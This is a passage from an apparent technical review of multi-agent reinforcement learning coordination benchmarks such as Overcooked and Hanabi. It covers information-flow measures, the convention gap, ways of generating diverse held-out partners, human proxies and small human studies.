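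- *Directed action information* = the average over all steps of I(Pᵢ; Aⱼ | Pⱼ). This is how much agent i's past helps to predict what agent j does next, beyond j's own past.

Tessera and colleagues divide each of the last five by the uncertainty there was to explain, which gives a value from 0 to 1.

The cat-dog game shows how two of these measures differ. Suppose Alice and Bob share a code in which the bulb is on for a cat and off for a dog. Before Bob looks at the bulb, his own past leaves the two guesses equally likely, but Alice's past determines which one he will make, so the directed action information at that step is one bit. The private information flow is zero because it is calculated with Bob's current observation, including the bulb, already known. Once we know what Bob sees, Alice's knowledge adds nothing, so this measure does not capture successful communication after the message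 arrives.

### The audit of 37 scenarios

Tessera and colleagues applied the diagnostics to 37 scenarios from seven groups of benchmarks. In each they trained agents with and without memory, using ten seeds and up to two versions of PPO. (The versions differ in whether an agent's estimate of future reward can draw on the other agents' information during training.)

Estimates of mutual information from limited data are often above zero even when two quantities are unrelated. To allow for this, the researchers shuffled the order of each agent's actions within each episode and recalculated the measures. Shuffling preserves how often an agent takes each action but breaks the link with its observations and partners. A result counted only if it exceeded the average for the shuffled data. The score gap also had to be statistically significant for memory to count as helpful.

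The table shows how many scenarios met each criterion. MPE is a set of simple games with moving particles, SMAX simulates StarCraft-style combat, and MaBrax divides a robot's body among several agents.

| Benchmark | Scenarios | Memory helps | Private information flow | Action–action coupling | Directed action information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| SMAX, original maps | 9 | 9 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
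| SMAX, revised maps | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| MaBrax | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Hanabi | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Original Overcooked | 5 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| OvercookedV2 | 11 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 11 |

The recurrent agents' actions depended on their history in all 37 scenarios, but memory helped in 16 of them (43%).

Private information flow appeared in 20% of the original Overcooked layouts and 82% of OvercookedV2's. This rise can't show that the cooks told each other the recipe, though Tessera and colleagues see it as support for the measure because OvercookedV2 hides information from one cook by design. Agents that act separately choose their actions from their own observations, memory and private randomness. Once we know what an agent has seen and done, nothing about its partner can help predict its next action, so the true private information flow between such agents is always zero and the positive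 values must be estimation errors.

These errors can be large. A memoryless agent can't use its history, so its history–action relevance should be zero. In the original Coordination Ring, the estimate for memoryless agents averaged 0.17, higher than the 0.09 for recurrent ones. The error arises when the estimator captures only part of the link between an agent's action and its own observation. Shuffling breaks that link too, so it doesn't correct the error.

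Directed action information is better evidence, because the partner's latest move can affect it. Among the MPE games, it was highest in Speaker-Listener, where a stationary agent sees the goal and has to guide another agent using a narrow message channel. It appeared in two of five Overcooked layouts and in all eleven OvercookedV2 layouts. However, a cook who merely blocks the way also influences the partner's next move, so this measure detects influence, not necessarily communication.

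### Trained agents and the task itself

Memory helped in none of the OvercookedV2 layouts, which is surprising because several of them seem to need it. One reason may be that the cooks can store information in the kitchen. If the informed cook leaves an onion on the counter, the partner can see it and doesn't have to remember it.

Training also affects the result. In Demo Cook Simple, recurrent teams typically scored about 61 points less than memoryless ones. A recurrent network can learn to ignore its memory, so having memory can't lower the best possible score. The recurrent agents had not learned to play as well. Tessera and colleagues note that a stronger or weaker algorithm could give a different result for the same scenario.

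The choice of partner also matters, because the audit tested agents only with the partners they had trained with. In the two layouts for test-time protocol formation, strangers have to remember which signals led to correct deliveries, but a trained pair already shares a code and doesn't need to. The median difference between recurrent and memoryless teams was −2.5 points in one layout and 0.9 in the other. A designer can conclude that trained pairs don't benefit from memory there, but strangers still might.

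### The convention gap

Hanabi allows a more exact check, because its rules determine what each hint literally reveals. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, compare how often cards should fail on that information with how often they do fail:

convention gap = average literal failure probability − actual failure rate

The literal failure probability is the chance that a played card won't fit on its stack, given all the hints so far and the cards in view. It ignores why the partner chose each hint. A positive gap means players fail less often than the literal information predicts.

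In an example from the paper, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and has a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. The possible copies not in the player's view are one each of red 2, red 3, red 4, red 5, blue 2 and blue 5, and two of blue 4. If the hints give no information about the rest of the hand, each of these eight copies is equally likely. Three of them fit, so the literal failure probability is 5/8, or 62.5%.

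Suppose a player makes eight plays, each with a 62.5% predicted chance of failing, and only one fails. The actual failure rate is 12.5%, so the gap is 50 percentage points. If the player also makes eight plays that are certain to succeed, the predicted rate falls to 31.25%, the actual rate to 6.25% and the gap to 25 points, even though the player has read the partner's hints equally well. The gap therefore depends on what share of the player's plays are risky, and an agent that plays only safe cards has a gap of zero whatever its partner does.

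Fukushima and colleagues prove that the gap approaches zero over many games if three conditions hold. The shuffle must be fair, the player must rely only on what it has seen in the game, and the partner's choices must reveal nothing about the hidden cards beyond their literal content. Every deck that fits the visible record is then equally likely, so the literal probability is correct. In simulations that met these conditions, the gap was −0.01 points over about two million plays.

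If the first two conditions hold, a nonzero gap shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but it doesn't prove that the players share a convention. In one simulation, a program that plays the card its partner hinted reached a gap of 15.5 points only because the partner preferred to hint playable cards.

### Off-belief agents and people

Fukushima and colleagues measured the gap for off-belief learning, whose first level reads hints almost literally and whose higher levels interpret more. They also measured it for people in 425 two-player games on the website hanab.live:

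| Players | Predicted failure rate | Actual failure rate | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

Higher-level agents play cards that look riskier based on the literal information, yet they fail less often than level 1 does. The gap between apparent risk and actual failure is largest for people, but they averaged 18.5 points per game, below level 5's score of about 24. These people are also not typical players, since the website's community publishes and teaches a system of conventions.

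The gap also depends on the partner. In an older set of games between people and three programs, the cards people played had a similar literal probability of failing with each program, from 38% to 41%. The gap was 24.1 and 20.2 points with the two programs that chose hints according to what they wanted the person to do, but 6.2 points with the third, which chose hints to add information the person lacked. The difference remained when Fukushima and colleagues compared the same people's games with different partners.

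*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) later located the conventions more precisely by sorting plays according to the partner's last action and what hints had revealed about the card. About three quarters of level 5's gap came from agents playing a card immediately after the partner hinted its colour. These plays should fail 41.1% of the time but fail only 0.8%. The agents have evidently learned that a colour hint marks a card as playable.

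People and level 5 do about the same in that situation, but they differ most when the partner's hint points to another card. For plays made just after a colour hint of this kind, the gap was 61.3 points for people and 13.7 for level 5. After rank hints, the gaps were 41.1 and 10.3. In 193 of the human plays, no hint had ever pointed to the card played. These plays should have failed 69.6% of the time, but only 5.7% did.

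This fits a convention the community calls a *finesse*. Players agree beforehand that a hint about one card can be a cue to play another card at a fixed place in the hand. Level 5 almost never attempts such plays. Fukushima and Puphal found the same human pattern in a second collection of 1,858 games, though these games came from the same website and community.

An average gap can't reveal a difference like this. A benchmark might contain agents with large gaps and still have no partner that uses the kind of hint people rely on.

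### Blocking conventions

A large gap in some situation doesn't show that the team's score depends on it. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal changed the behaviour of level-5 agents without retraining them:

1. They chose a category of plays with a large total contribution to the gap.
2. Whenever an agent was about to make such a play, the program ruled it out and the agent took its next-best action.
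3. They compared the scores with those of unblocked agents on the same 1,000 decks.
4. They repeated the test with plays blocked at random equally often, to measure the cost of the disruption alone.

Blocking the category that contributed most lowered the score by 0.39 points, and random blocking lowered it by 0.27. Only the difference, about 0.12 points, was specific to the convention, and its margin of error includes zero. Blocking the top eight categories one at a time lowered the score by 0.77 points in total, while blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84.

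The reason seems to be that agents can use the same information in other ways. In a related test, the researchers blocked every play made right after a colour hint. The agents often played the card one turn later, and their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. When the researchers instead banned all plays of cards identified only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points and the gap shrank to 3.5.

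Removing one signal from a task is a poor test of whether the task needs conventions, because agents may have substitutes for that signal. A fair test has to remove the signal and its likely substitutes at the same time, then compare the drop in performance with the drop caused by random disruption. Even then, agents might recover some of that performance if they could retrain.

### Two readings of Hanabi

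The audit seems to suggest that Hanabi hardly requires agents to reason about each other, while the convention gap suggests that they do so constantly. Most of the disagreement disappears once we look at what each measure counts:

| Measure | Result in Hanabi | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Memory–reactive gap | 0.28 points, not significant | The observation already includes a record of past hints |
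| Private information flow | No higher than in shuffled data | A hint becomes part of the receiver's own observation |
| Action–action coupling | No higher than in shuffled data | Players take turns |
| Directed action information | Higher than in shuffled data | A player's last move affects what the partner does next |
| Convention gap | Up to 21.68 points for agents | The choice of hint carries more than its literal content |

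An agent can follow some conventions without memory. Level 5's most common convention is to play a card as soon as the partner hints its colour, and the current observation includes that hint. Other conventions depend on older hints, and Level 5 has a gap of about 62 points on cards whose colour the partner hinted several actions earlier. But the standard software keeps track of those hints, so even a memoryless agent can look them up. The agents in the 2025 study also saw the entire discard pile, and Tessera and colleagues note that a different choice of observations might make memory necessary. A designer who wants Hanabi to test memory should start by removing the hint records and the discard pile from the observations.

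The audit used ordinary PPO agents, while the convention gap results come from people and agents trained with off-belief learning, so neither result necessarily applies to all good Hanabi players.

Memory may matter more with unseen partners than the audit suggests. In *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (2025) trained recurrent and memoryless PPO agents in Hanabi, changing the size of the reward for varied actions. Memoryless agents needed a much larger reward before agents from separate runs became compatible. The researchers suggest that an agent with only its latest observation struggles to work out what its partner means, and so must rely on very specialised conventions.

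The audit set this reward to 0.01 in Hanabi. At that setting, Forkel and colleagues' recurrent agents averaged 24.51 points in self-play but only 15.45 in cross-play. Raising the reward to 0.05 barely changed the self-play average (24.48) but increased the cross-play average to 24.45. A self-play comparison can therefore miss a nine-point difference in scores with unfamiliar partners, so a designer should also measure the memory–reactive gap in cross-play.

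## Where should held-out partners come from, and how different must they be?

A task with several workable conventions tests coordination only if the test partners follow different ones. If all twenty partners in a pool behave alike, an agent can score well with all of them and still fail with a new one. Ideally the pool would resemble the partners an agent will meet in use, but designers rarely know who those will be, so they have to choose among substitutes.

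### Common sources of partners

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, compared the kinds of partner that earlier Overcooked studies had used. Their ratings, slightly simplified, are:

| Source | Cost | Repeatable | New to the tested agent | Varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | High | No | Yes | Yes |
| Human proxies | Medium | Yes | Yes | No |
| Self-play agents | Low | Yes | No | No |
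| Adaptive agents from other ZSC methods | Low | Yes | No | No |
| Scripted agents | High | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agents that act at random | Low | Yes | Yes | No |

Self-play agents are easy to produce, but many ZSC methods also train with a population of them, so testing with them partly repeats the training. Changing the random seed doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues found that populations trained with different seeds, settings and network designs behaved much alike. The problem doesn't apply to every method, however. Off-belief learning, for example, doesn't train agents with a self-play population.

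Pairing each method's adaptive agents with those of every other method causes a different problem, because some agents will meet partners from their own training, or even copies of themselves. Leaving out those pairings gives each method a different set of partners, so their average scores are no longer comparable.

A scripted agent follows hand-written rules. Its designer knows exactly what it does, but somebody has to write new rules for every game. Wang and colleagues rate scripted agents as varied but warn that rules for complex games may not provide enough variety.

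Hanabi researchers began with scripted partners. *Diverse Agents for Ad-Hoc Cooperation in Hanabi* (2019) describes an early pool of agents that work through an ordered list of rules and act on the first one that applies. The pool also included a random agent and a "flawed" one that made risky plays and gave random hints. In a 2019 competition that grew out of this work, one agent averaged 20.57 with copies of itself but 13.28 with mixed partners. Such a drop is hard to interpret because a partner like the flawed one lowers everybody's score.

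Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Generating and Adapting to Diverse Ad-Hoc Cooperation Agents in Hanabi*, searched systematically for varied agents using MAP-Elites, an algorithm that divides possible behaviours into a grid and keeps the best agent it finds for each cell. Their measures of behaviour included how often an agent gives a hint when it can, and how much it knows about the cards it plays. The resulting agents are varied by design, but they still follow simple rules. Cui, Lupu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Diversity in Hanabi*, object that this approach produced no strong agents, which they define as those scoring above 19 points.

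### Partners trained on event rewards

ZSC-Eval, the software that Wang and colleagues built for Overcooked and a football simulation, replaces rules with rewards. It rests on the assumption that the partners an agent will meet can be described as pursuing some reward. Each candidate partner learns to maximise

r_w = r + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + w_m e_m

where r is the game's own reward, e_j is 1 when event j happens and 0 otherwise, and w_j is the weight on that event. In Overcooked the events include taking a dish, putting an ingredient in a pot and delivering a soup. A weight of −20 on deliveries produces a cook that leaves serving to its partner, while a weight of 10 on potting produces one that is keen to fill pots.

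The procedure has six steps:

1. The program draws a set of weights at random, with at most three preferences and none larger than 20 in size.
2. It trains two agents together. One receives the altered reward, and the other receives only the game's reward and so learns an approximate best response.
3. It drops the candidate if the pair can't deliver a single soup.
4. It repeats this to build a pool of up to 194 candidates.
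5. It selects a small, varied subset.
6. It adds an earlier version of each selected partner, from a point in training when the best response scored about half as much with it.

Limiting the weights rules out very strange behaviour, and the game's own reward gives every partner a reason to get soup made. The earlier versions add variety in skill. Each tested agent then plays 50 episodes with each of 20 partners (30 partners in two of the kitchens).

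### Different partners that need the same reply

Randomly drawn weights can produce many similar candidates, which would dominate an average. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues select the partners whose best responses differ most, rather than those whose behavior differs most, because partners who act differently may still have the same best response.

They describe each best response by a list of event counts, θᵢ, and fill a table K with the products of these lists, K_ij = θᵢ · θⱼ. The program looks for the subset of partners whose table has the largest determinant, a measure they call best-response diversity. For two partners,

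det K = (θ₁ · θ₁)(θ₂ · θ₂) − (θ₁ · θ₂)²

If the two lists are drawn as arrows, this is the squared area of the parallelogram they span. It is zero when the arrows point the same way and, for arrows of fixed lengths, largest when they are at right angles.

Suppose a kitchen makes onion soup and tomato soup. Partner A only puts onions in pots, partner B only puts tomatoes in pots, and partner C only serves. We can write each cook's behaviour as (onions potted, tomatoes potted, soups served), scaled so that the largest count is 1. The best response to either A or B is to serve, (0, 0, 1). The best response to C is to fill pots, for example with onions, (1, 0, 0).

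| Pair of partners | Determinant from the partners' own behaviour | Determinant from the best replies |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 × 1 − 0² = 1 | 1 × 1 − 1² = 0 |
| A and C | 1 × 1 − 0² = 1 | 1 × 1 − 0² = 1 |

Partners A and B behave as differently from each other as A and C do. But an agent that can only serve would do perfectly with both A and B, so testing with them measures the same skill twice, whereas doing well with both A and C requires two skills.

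In Coordination Ring, Wang and colleagues found that selecting partners by their best responses gave more varied best responses than selecting them by their behaviour. The selection method nearly guarantees this. A less predictable result was that the partners selected by best responses also varied more in their own behaviour, for instance using the counters more.

Doubling every count in one reply multiplies the determinant by four, so raw counts favour busy pairs and frequent events. Yang and colleagues, who used the same recipe to choose their twelve test partners, reduce this effect by dividing each count by the highest one in the candidate pool. The determinant is also zero whenever there are more partners than types of event. Wang and colleagues saw their values rise, fall and reach zero as they enlarged the subset, and attributed this to replies that were combinations of one another.

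More seriously, event counts leave out where and in what order things happen. If one partner walks clockwise around the island and another walks anticlockwise, the best replies to them may involve the same numbers of onions, dishes and deliveries. The determinant would then not distinguish the two partners, even though their conventions conflict in the way a ZSC test needs. A designer who expects conventions about direction or signalling has to include events that record them.

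### Scoring against the best response

An average score gives most weight to the partners with whom high scores are possible. ZSC-Eval therefore divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response:

best-response proximity = J(agent, partner) / J(best response, partner)

This can reverse a ranking, as two invented agents show:

| | Skilled partner (best response scores 200) | Weak partner (best response scores 40) | Average score | Average proximity |
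|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent X | 180 | 10 | 95 | 0.575 |
| Agent Y | 140 | 36 | 88 | 0.80 |

X has the higher average, but it fails with the weak partner where a suitable agent would not. The ratio also accounts for partners like the flawed Hanabi agent, because a partner that no agent can play well with lowers both the numerator and the denominator.

A proximity of 1 may be out of reach for any agent, because each best response has trained with its partner, while the tested agent has to work out which partner it has during play. The denominator is also only an estimate, and a poorly trained best response lowers it, which makes the tested agent look better than it is.

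Wang and colleagues combine the ratios with an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters and averages the rest. The result is more stable, but it can hide the failures a ZSC test should find. An agent that scores 0.8 with fifteen partners and 0 with the other five has an interquartile mean of 0.8. Results reported with this average should also include the score with each partner.

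### Agreement with tests on people

To check the artificial partners against people, Wang and colleagues recruited 152 participants through a university, of whom 145 gave usable data. Each played one-minute games with seven agents in two kitchens. The researchers then ranked five training methods by their scores with people and compared this ranking with those from three kinds of artificial partner.

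They measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. All the rankings put plain self-play last, which raises the agreement without showing much, so the last two columns give the correlation recalculated for the other four methods:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit | Coordination Ring, without self-play | Counter Circuit, without self-play |
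|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZSC-Eval partners | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| Human proxies | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Self-play agents | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.4 | −0.8 |

The self-play partners are clearly a poor guide in Counter Circuit. The method COLE ranked first with them but fourth with people, and the method that ranked first with people ranked fourth with them. The evidence for ZSC-Eval is weaker than a correlation of 1.00 suggests, because two random rankings of four methods would be identical one time in 24, and the human proxies did just as well as ZSC-Eval in Coordination Ring.

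Training and testing also overlap for one of the ranked methods, hidden-utility self-play (HSP). HSP trains its agents with partners built from event rewards, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they build their test partners in much the same way. The test partners are therefore not strictly held out for HSP. HSP came first in 48% of their rankings across nine kitchens and three population sizes. It also came first when paired with people in Counter Circuit, so its success isn't just an artefact of the overlap, but it came only third with people in Coordination Ring.

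Another weakness is that a person has to choose the events. Wang and colleagues concede that this takes a thorough understanding of the task and that the events chosen may not cover all the partners an agent will meet.

### Strong partners and uninformative kitchens

Wang and colleagues split the partners at their median self-play score. With the stronger half, every method's agents tended to reach a smaller share of the best response's score, and training with a larger population helped less. They suggest that the training populations contain too few different kinds of expert. A skilled partner may also have a more definite plan, which makes coordination harder for an agent that expects a different one. Testing only with beginners would hide this weakness, so a benchmark should report scores by partner skill.

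In the Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages kitchens, the methods scored similarly, and even plain self-play did well. The differences grew in new kitchens where the cooks have to pass ingredients in both directions or share a narrow corridor, and again when Wang and colleagues added more recipes to old kitchens. They recommend adding task complexity first. But harder tasks also widen the gap between strong and weak cooks, so a larger spread of scores doesn't prove that the new kitchens contain more conflicting conventions.

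In the football test, where three attackers face one defender and a goalkeeper, self-play reached a proximity of 0.20, while the six ZSC methods ranged from 0.66 to 0.81. Five of those six scored between 0.75 and 0.81 with overlapping error margins, so the test can't rank those five.

### Partners with incompatible conventions

Event rewards produce partners with different habits, but these habits may all be compatible with a flexible cook. Charakorn, Manoonpong and Dilokthanakul (2023), in *Generating Diverse Cooperative Agents by Learning Incompatible Policies*, train for incompatibility directly. In their method, LIPO, every agent in a population tries to score well with its own copy and badly with the rest. In simplified form, agent i maximises

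J(πᵢ, πᵢ) − λ × (its cross-play score with the other agents)

where λ sets the importance of incompatibility. The method relies on a proof that incompatible policies can't be similar. If two policies chose nearly the same actions in every situation, swapping one for the other would hardly change the score, so a large drop guarantees a real difference in behaviour. This avoids a weakness of measures that only compare actions. Cui and colleagues give the example of a humanoid robot that can look "diverse" by wiggling a finger at different moments instead of learning another way to walk.

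In a version of Overcooked with several recipes, Charakorn and colleagues found that agents trained with a LIPO population were more robust than those trained with populations from other methods. However, *Efficient Generation of Diverse Cooperative Agents with World Models* (2025) points out that training all the agents at once can be unstable, because each agent is trained to avoid the others' conventions while those are still changing.

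Incompatibility also doesn't guarantee that the pool covers every convention. *Minimum Coverage Sets for Training Robust Ad Hoc Teamwork Agents* (Rahman, Cui and Stone, 2023) shows this with a game in which players have to meet at one of several corners. A complete set of partners has one for each of four corners, and the LIPO objective scores it 36 − 48α, where α is the weight on incompatibility. A set with two partners heading for corner A and two for corner B scores 40 − 40α. The second set therefore scores higher by 4 + 8α, for every positive α. An agent trained with it would get no practice at the other two corners, and a test that used the same set would not reveal this.

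### Partners that sabotage strangers

An agent can also lower its cross-play score without learning a new convention. Suppose a cook starts every episode by stepping left. It cooperates if the other cook does the same, and otherwise stands in front of the pot until time runs out. It loses one step with its own copy and earns nothing with anyone else, which is almost ideal under the LIPO objective. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) calls such a signal a handshake.

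Cui and colleagues found this behaviour in Hanabi. Agents trained for high self-play and low cross-play scores learned to tell whether they were playing with a copy, and if they weren't, they deliberately played cards that didn't fit. Doing well with such a partner requires knowing the moves it uses to recognise a copy, and that knowledge is no help with any sensible new partner.

Dividing an agent's score by the best response's score doesn't expose a saboteur. The saboteur's own copy performs the handshake and scores well, so the denominator is high and every tested agent appears to have failed badly. A designer can check for sabotage by having a stranger play the opening moves and then giving the stranger's seat to the partner's own copy. A partner with an unusual but cooperative convention should resume cooperating, while a saboteur may not. A partner that doesn't resume may instead be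 brittle, but that is equally a reason to leave it out of the pool.

Adversarial diversity, the method that Cui and colleagues propose, prevents sabotage during training. It starts with an existing agent, the repulser, and trains a new one whose conventions clash with it:

1. At every move, the program draws the new agent's partner afresh. With probability λ the partner is the repulser, and otherwise it is a copy of the new agent.
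2. If the repulser comes up, the reward changes sign, so that a good result counts against the new agent.
3. The program also draws a new set of hidden cards, chosen to fit the assumption that the partner it has just drawn made all the earlier moves.
4. The new agent learns from the simulated next moves.

Because the draw doesn't depend on what has happened so far, the agent can't tell from the history who its partner is. It therefore can't play badly only with strangers, and has to find moves that its copy will understand and the repulser will misread. For example, the copy might take a colour hint as "play this card" while the repulser takes it as "discard it". To prevent arbitrary codes, the method builds on off-belief learning and interprets the copy's past moves with the policy from the level below.

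Cui and colleagues require test partners to be skilled, to follow really different strategies, and to be *reasonable*, meaning that they don't sabotage, don't rely on arbitrary symmetry-breaking, and lose points gradually when paired with an unfamiliar partner. Held-out partners should therefore differ enough to need different responses, but a competent stranger who works out what a partner is doing should still score well with it.

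The method needs a game in which players take turns, see each other's actions and have hidden information to reinterpret, so it suits Hanabi but not the original Overcooked, which hides nothing. For games like Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues propose *mixed play*. They use a mixture of self-play and cross-play to reach a situation, then train the agent to cooperate with a copy of itself from there. The agent can no longer infer from an odd opening that its partner is a stranger, so it loses points if it sabotages the game. Their method also trains one agent at a time and freezes the earlier ones, which makes training more stable.

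### Human proxies in Hanabi

If an agent will work with people, it makes sense to base its test partners' conventions on human play. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) did this for Hanabi in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (AH2AC2). They collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from hanab.live and used a two-stage process to train two human proxies for each version of the game.

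The first stage is behavioural cloning. A network with memory is given one player's view of the game and trained to predict that player's next action. The resulting clones play well in familiar positions but badly in unfamiliar ones. When paired with copies of themselves, the two-player clones scored zero in 11% and 18% of games, and the three-player clones in 76% and 66%.

In the second stage, the clone practises with its own copy by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for drifting away from human play. The quantity it minimises is

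(1 − λ) × reinforcement learning loss + λ × KL(clone, proxy)

The KL term measures how much the proxy's action probabilities differ from the clone's, and λ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. The finished proxies scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. They averaged about 23 points in two-player games and 21 in three-player games.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked in several ways whether the proxies still played like people. The two-player proxies predicted the human action in unseen games 63% of the time, three and eight percentage points below the clones they started from. They gave hints 45% and 48% of the time when they could, compared with 47% for people, and they knew about as much as people did about the cards they played. But the last two measures are broad averages, and two players can match on both while using hints to mean different things.

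The proxies also play well with each other, which is reassuring about their quality but means the benchmark has two compatible partners for each version of the game rather than a pool of different ones. The human games all follow a family of conventions that the website's community teaches. The benchmark therefore measures compatibility with one community, even if, as Dizdarević and colleagues argue, players combine these conventions in many ways and the proxies can respond to an unexpected move because they take the whole history into account.

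### Keeping the proxies private

If the proxies were public, researchers could train an agent directly with them, and the partners would no longer be held out. Dizdarević and colleagues therefore keep them on a server. A team registers its experiment in advance and receives a key for a single run of 1,000 games. During the run, the server sends the agent only what a player would see. The team can train on 3,079 published human games, but the rest of the data stays private.

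The one-run rule matters as much as the secrecy. A team with unlimited attempts could submit many versions and keep the best, gradually fitting the agent to the proxies.

The table gives the average score with the proxies, followed by the median:

| Method | Two players | Three players |
|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 / 22 | not tested |
| Best response to a clone | 19.41 / 20 | 11.89 / 12 |
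| Fictitious co-play | 14.01 / 16 | 11.55 / 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 / 19 | 12.87 / 18 |
| Clone refined by reinforcement learning | 12.76 / 15 | 14.03 / 16 |
| Plain self-play | 10.16 / 14 | 6.34 / 0 |
| Clone alone | 2.12 / 0 | 3.31 / 0 |
| The proxies themselves | 22.76 / 23 | 20.86 / 21 |

Off-belief learning had the best two-player score although it used no human data. The clones in this table learned only from the published games. A best response to a clone trained on the full private data scored 22.59 with two players, so human data is very useful if there is enough of it. Other-Play's average is five points below its median, which suggests that many games went well and a sizeable minority scored zero.

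In the benchmark's second part, agents predict human moves. The clone on its own was the best predictor among the two-player baselines and by far the worst partner. The best response to a clone was one of the worst predictors but came second in actual play. Predicting a person's moves is evidently a different skill from playing well with that person, so the prediction score can't replace playing the games.

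How a proxy was built also affects the results. The same level of off-belief learning averages 21.04 here but averaged 16.76 with the human-like bot in Hu and colleagues' tests. Dizdarević and colleagues have not yet tested their proxies in games with people, which they call the ultimate validation.

### What a clone keeps of human play

Fukushima and Puphal looked for specific conventions that cloning might lose. They trained one clone on 1,700 of the published AH2AC2 games and, as a control, a second on the same amount of play by level-5 off-belief agents. Before training either clone, they registered the prediction that the clone of human play would keep common conventions and lose those that only people use.

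Neither clone could play with its own copy. The human clone scored zero in every game and the control in 97%. Fukushima and Puphal therefore paired each clone with a level-5 agent for 500 games and measured the convention gap, the number of percentage points by which plays fail less often than the hints literally predict:

| The card the player plays | People | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|
| The newest card, right after a colour hint about it | 51 to 52 | 59.9 |
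| A card, right after a colour hint about another card | 61.3 | −5.7 |
| A card, right after a rank hint about another card | 41.1 | −8.1 |
| The newest card, with no hint about it so far | 48.8 | −32.0 |
| An older card, with no hint about it so far | 43.2 | −17.6 |

The clone kept the common convention and lost the others. When it played a newest card that no hint had touched, it failed 95.5% of the time. The control clone kept most of its source's pattern, with a correlation of 0.93 across situations, so the method and the amount of data can't fully explain the loss. Fukushima and Puphal think the likely reason is rarity, since each kind of unhinted play makes up only about 1% of the human games.

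The choice of partner complicates this. Using a hint about one card to prompt the play of another works only if the sender means it that way, and level-5 agents don't use such hints. A perfect copy of a human player would also have been misled by them. The control doesn't settle the matter, because a clone of level 5 has no habit of reading hints this way. The test shows that these plays fail with a level-5 partner, but it is less clear that the human clone hadn't learned when people make them. Giving that clone positions from human games and checking whether it chooses the unhinted card at the right moments would show whether the partner or the clone's learning was at fault.

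Fukushima and Puphal also note that they did not test the AH2AC2 proxies, which were trained on far more games and then refined with reinforcement learning. In their control series, the correlation with the source rose from 0.84 with 1,858 games to 0.97 with 20,000, so proxies trained on more data may retain rare conventions. A benchmark with human proxies should report how the proxies handle each situation where a rare convention applies, because overall accuracy barely reflects plays that make up 1% of the total.

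### Results with real people

Tests with people provide the only direct evidence of how well agents coordinate with people, but they are small. In 2021 the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory held an internal Hanabi contest in which 21 people each played two games with each of seven agents. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winning agent, Cyclone, which averaged 16.5 points. That was about four points more than an agent based on off-belief learning, and a record at the time for play with people.

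Cyclone scores each possible move on twelve factors that people pay attention to, such as the chance that a card is playable. It multiplies each factor by a fixed weight, adds the results, and takes the move with the highest total. If a successful play is worth 1 and a safe discard 0.1, playing a card with a 50% chance of being playable is worth 0.5, so Cyclone plays it rather than discarding. Kantack first fitted the weights to 376 of his own decisions, which produced a clone that agreed with him 64% of the time. He then searched for weights that scored well when paired with that clone.

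The resulting agent played differently from a person. It discarded more often, probably so that its partner could discard less, and it was more cautious about a card that a hint had singled out, because people sometimes single out cards that can't be played. A rough copy of one person was thus good enough to train an agent that played well with 21 other people. Such a copy may not be good enough as a test partner, because scores with a test partner have to rank agents correctly, whereas a training partner only has to push the agent in a useful direction.

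Off-belief learning trailed in this contest but leads the two-player results in AH2AC2. The agents may have been different versions, and their partners differed too. The AH2AC2 proxies learned from a community that taught conventions, which the contest's players may not have known. Cyclone's 16.5 also can't be ranked fairly against the 15.75 that the Other-Play agent had averaged with members of a board-game club, because those partners were different as well.

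Human partners also learn during a test. The contest hid the agents' identities behind labels such as "Agent A", but a player could still use the first game with an agent to prepare for the second. Wang and colleagues shuffled the order of agents and kitchens, which spreads the effect of practice evenly across the agents but doesn't remove it. A strict zero-shot result would use only each person's first game with each agent.

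Yang and colleagues provide another small check on partners made from event rewards. They had 66 people play their partially observable cooking game with three agents in random order. People scored highest with the agent that had done best with the twelve artificial partners, and they ranked it first most often. With only three agents, this supports using the artificial partners to pick the best agent but gives little evidence about how well they order the rest.

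People don't always think better of the agents that score higher. In Wang and colleagues' study, opinions and scores broadly agreed, but Jha and colleagues' participants preferred an agent that scored lower. Kantack likewise reports that people regarded rule-based Hanabi agents as better teammates than learned agents with slightly higher scores. Designers of a benchmark for agents that will work with people therefore need to collect both scores and opinions, and to decide before the test which to use to rank the methods.

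## Why can agents that agree with their own copies still fail with strangers?

Testing agents with held-out partners or with people takes time and money, so many studies report only inter-seed cross-play, in which agents trained with the same code but different random seeds play each other. A high score shows that separate runs have learned compatible conventions, but not why. The agents may have found something in the game that any competent stranger would also find, or their shared code may have led them all to the same arbitrary choice.

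### Three levels of overfitting

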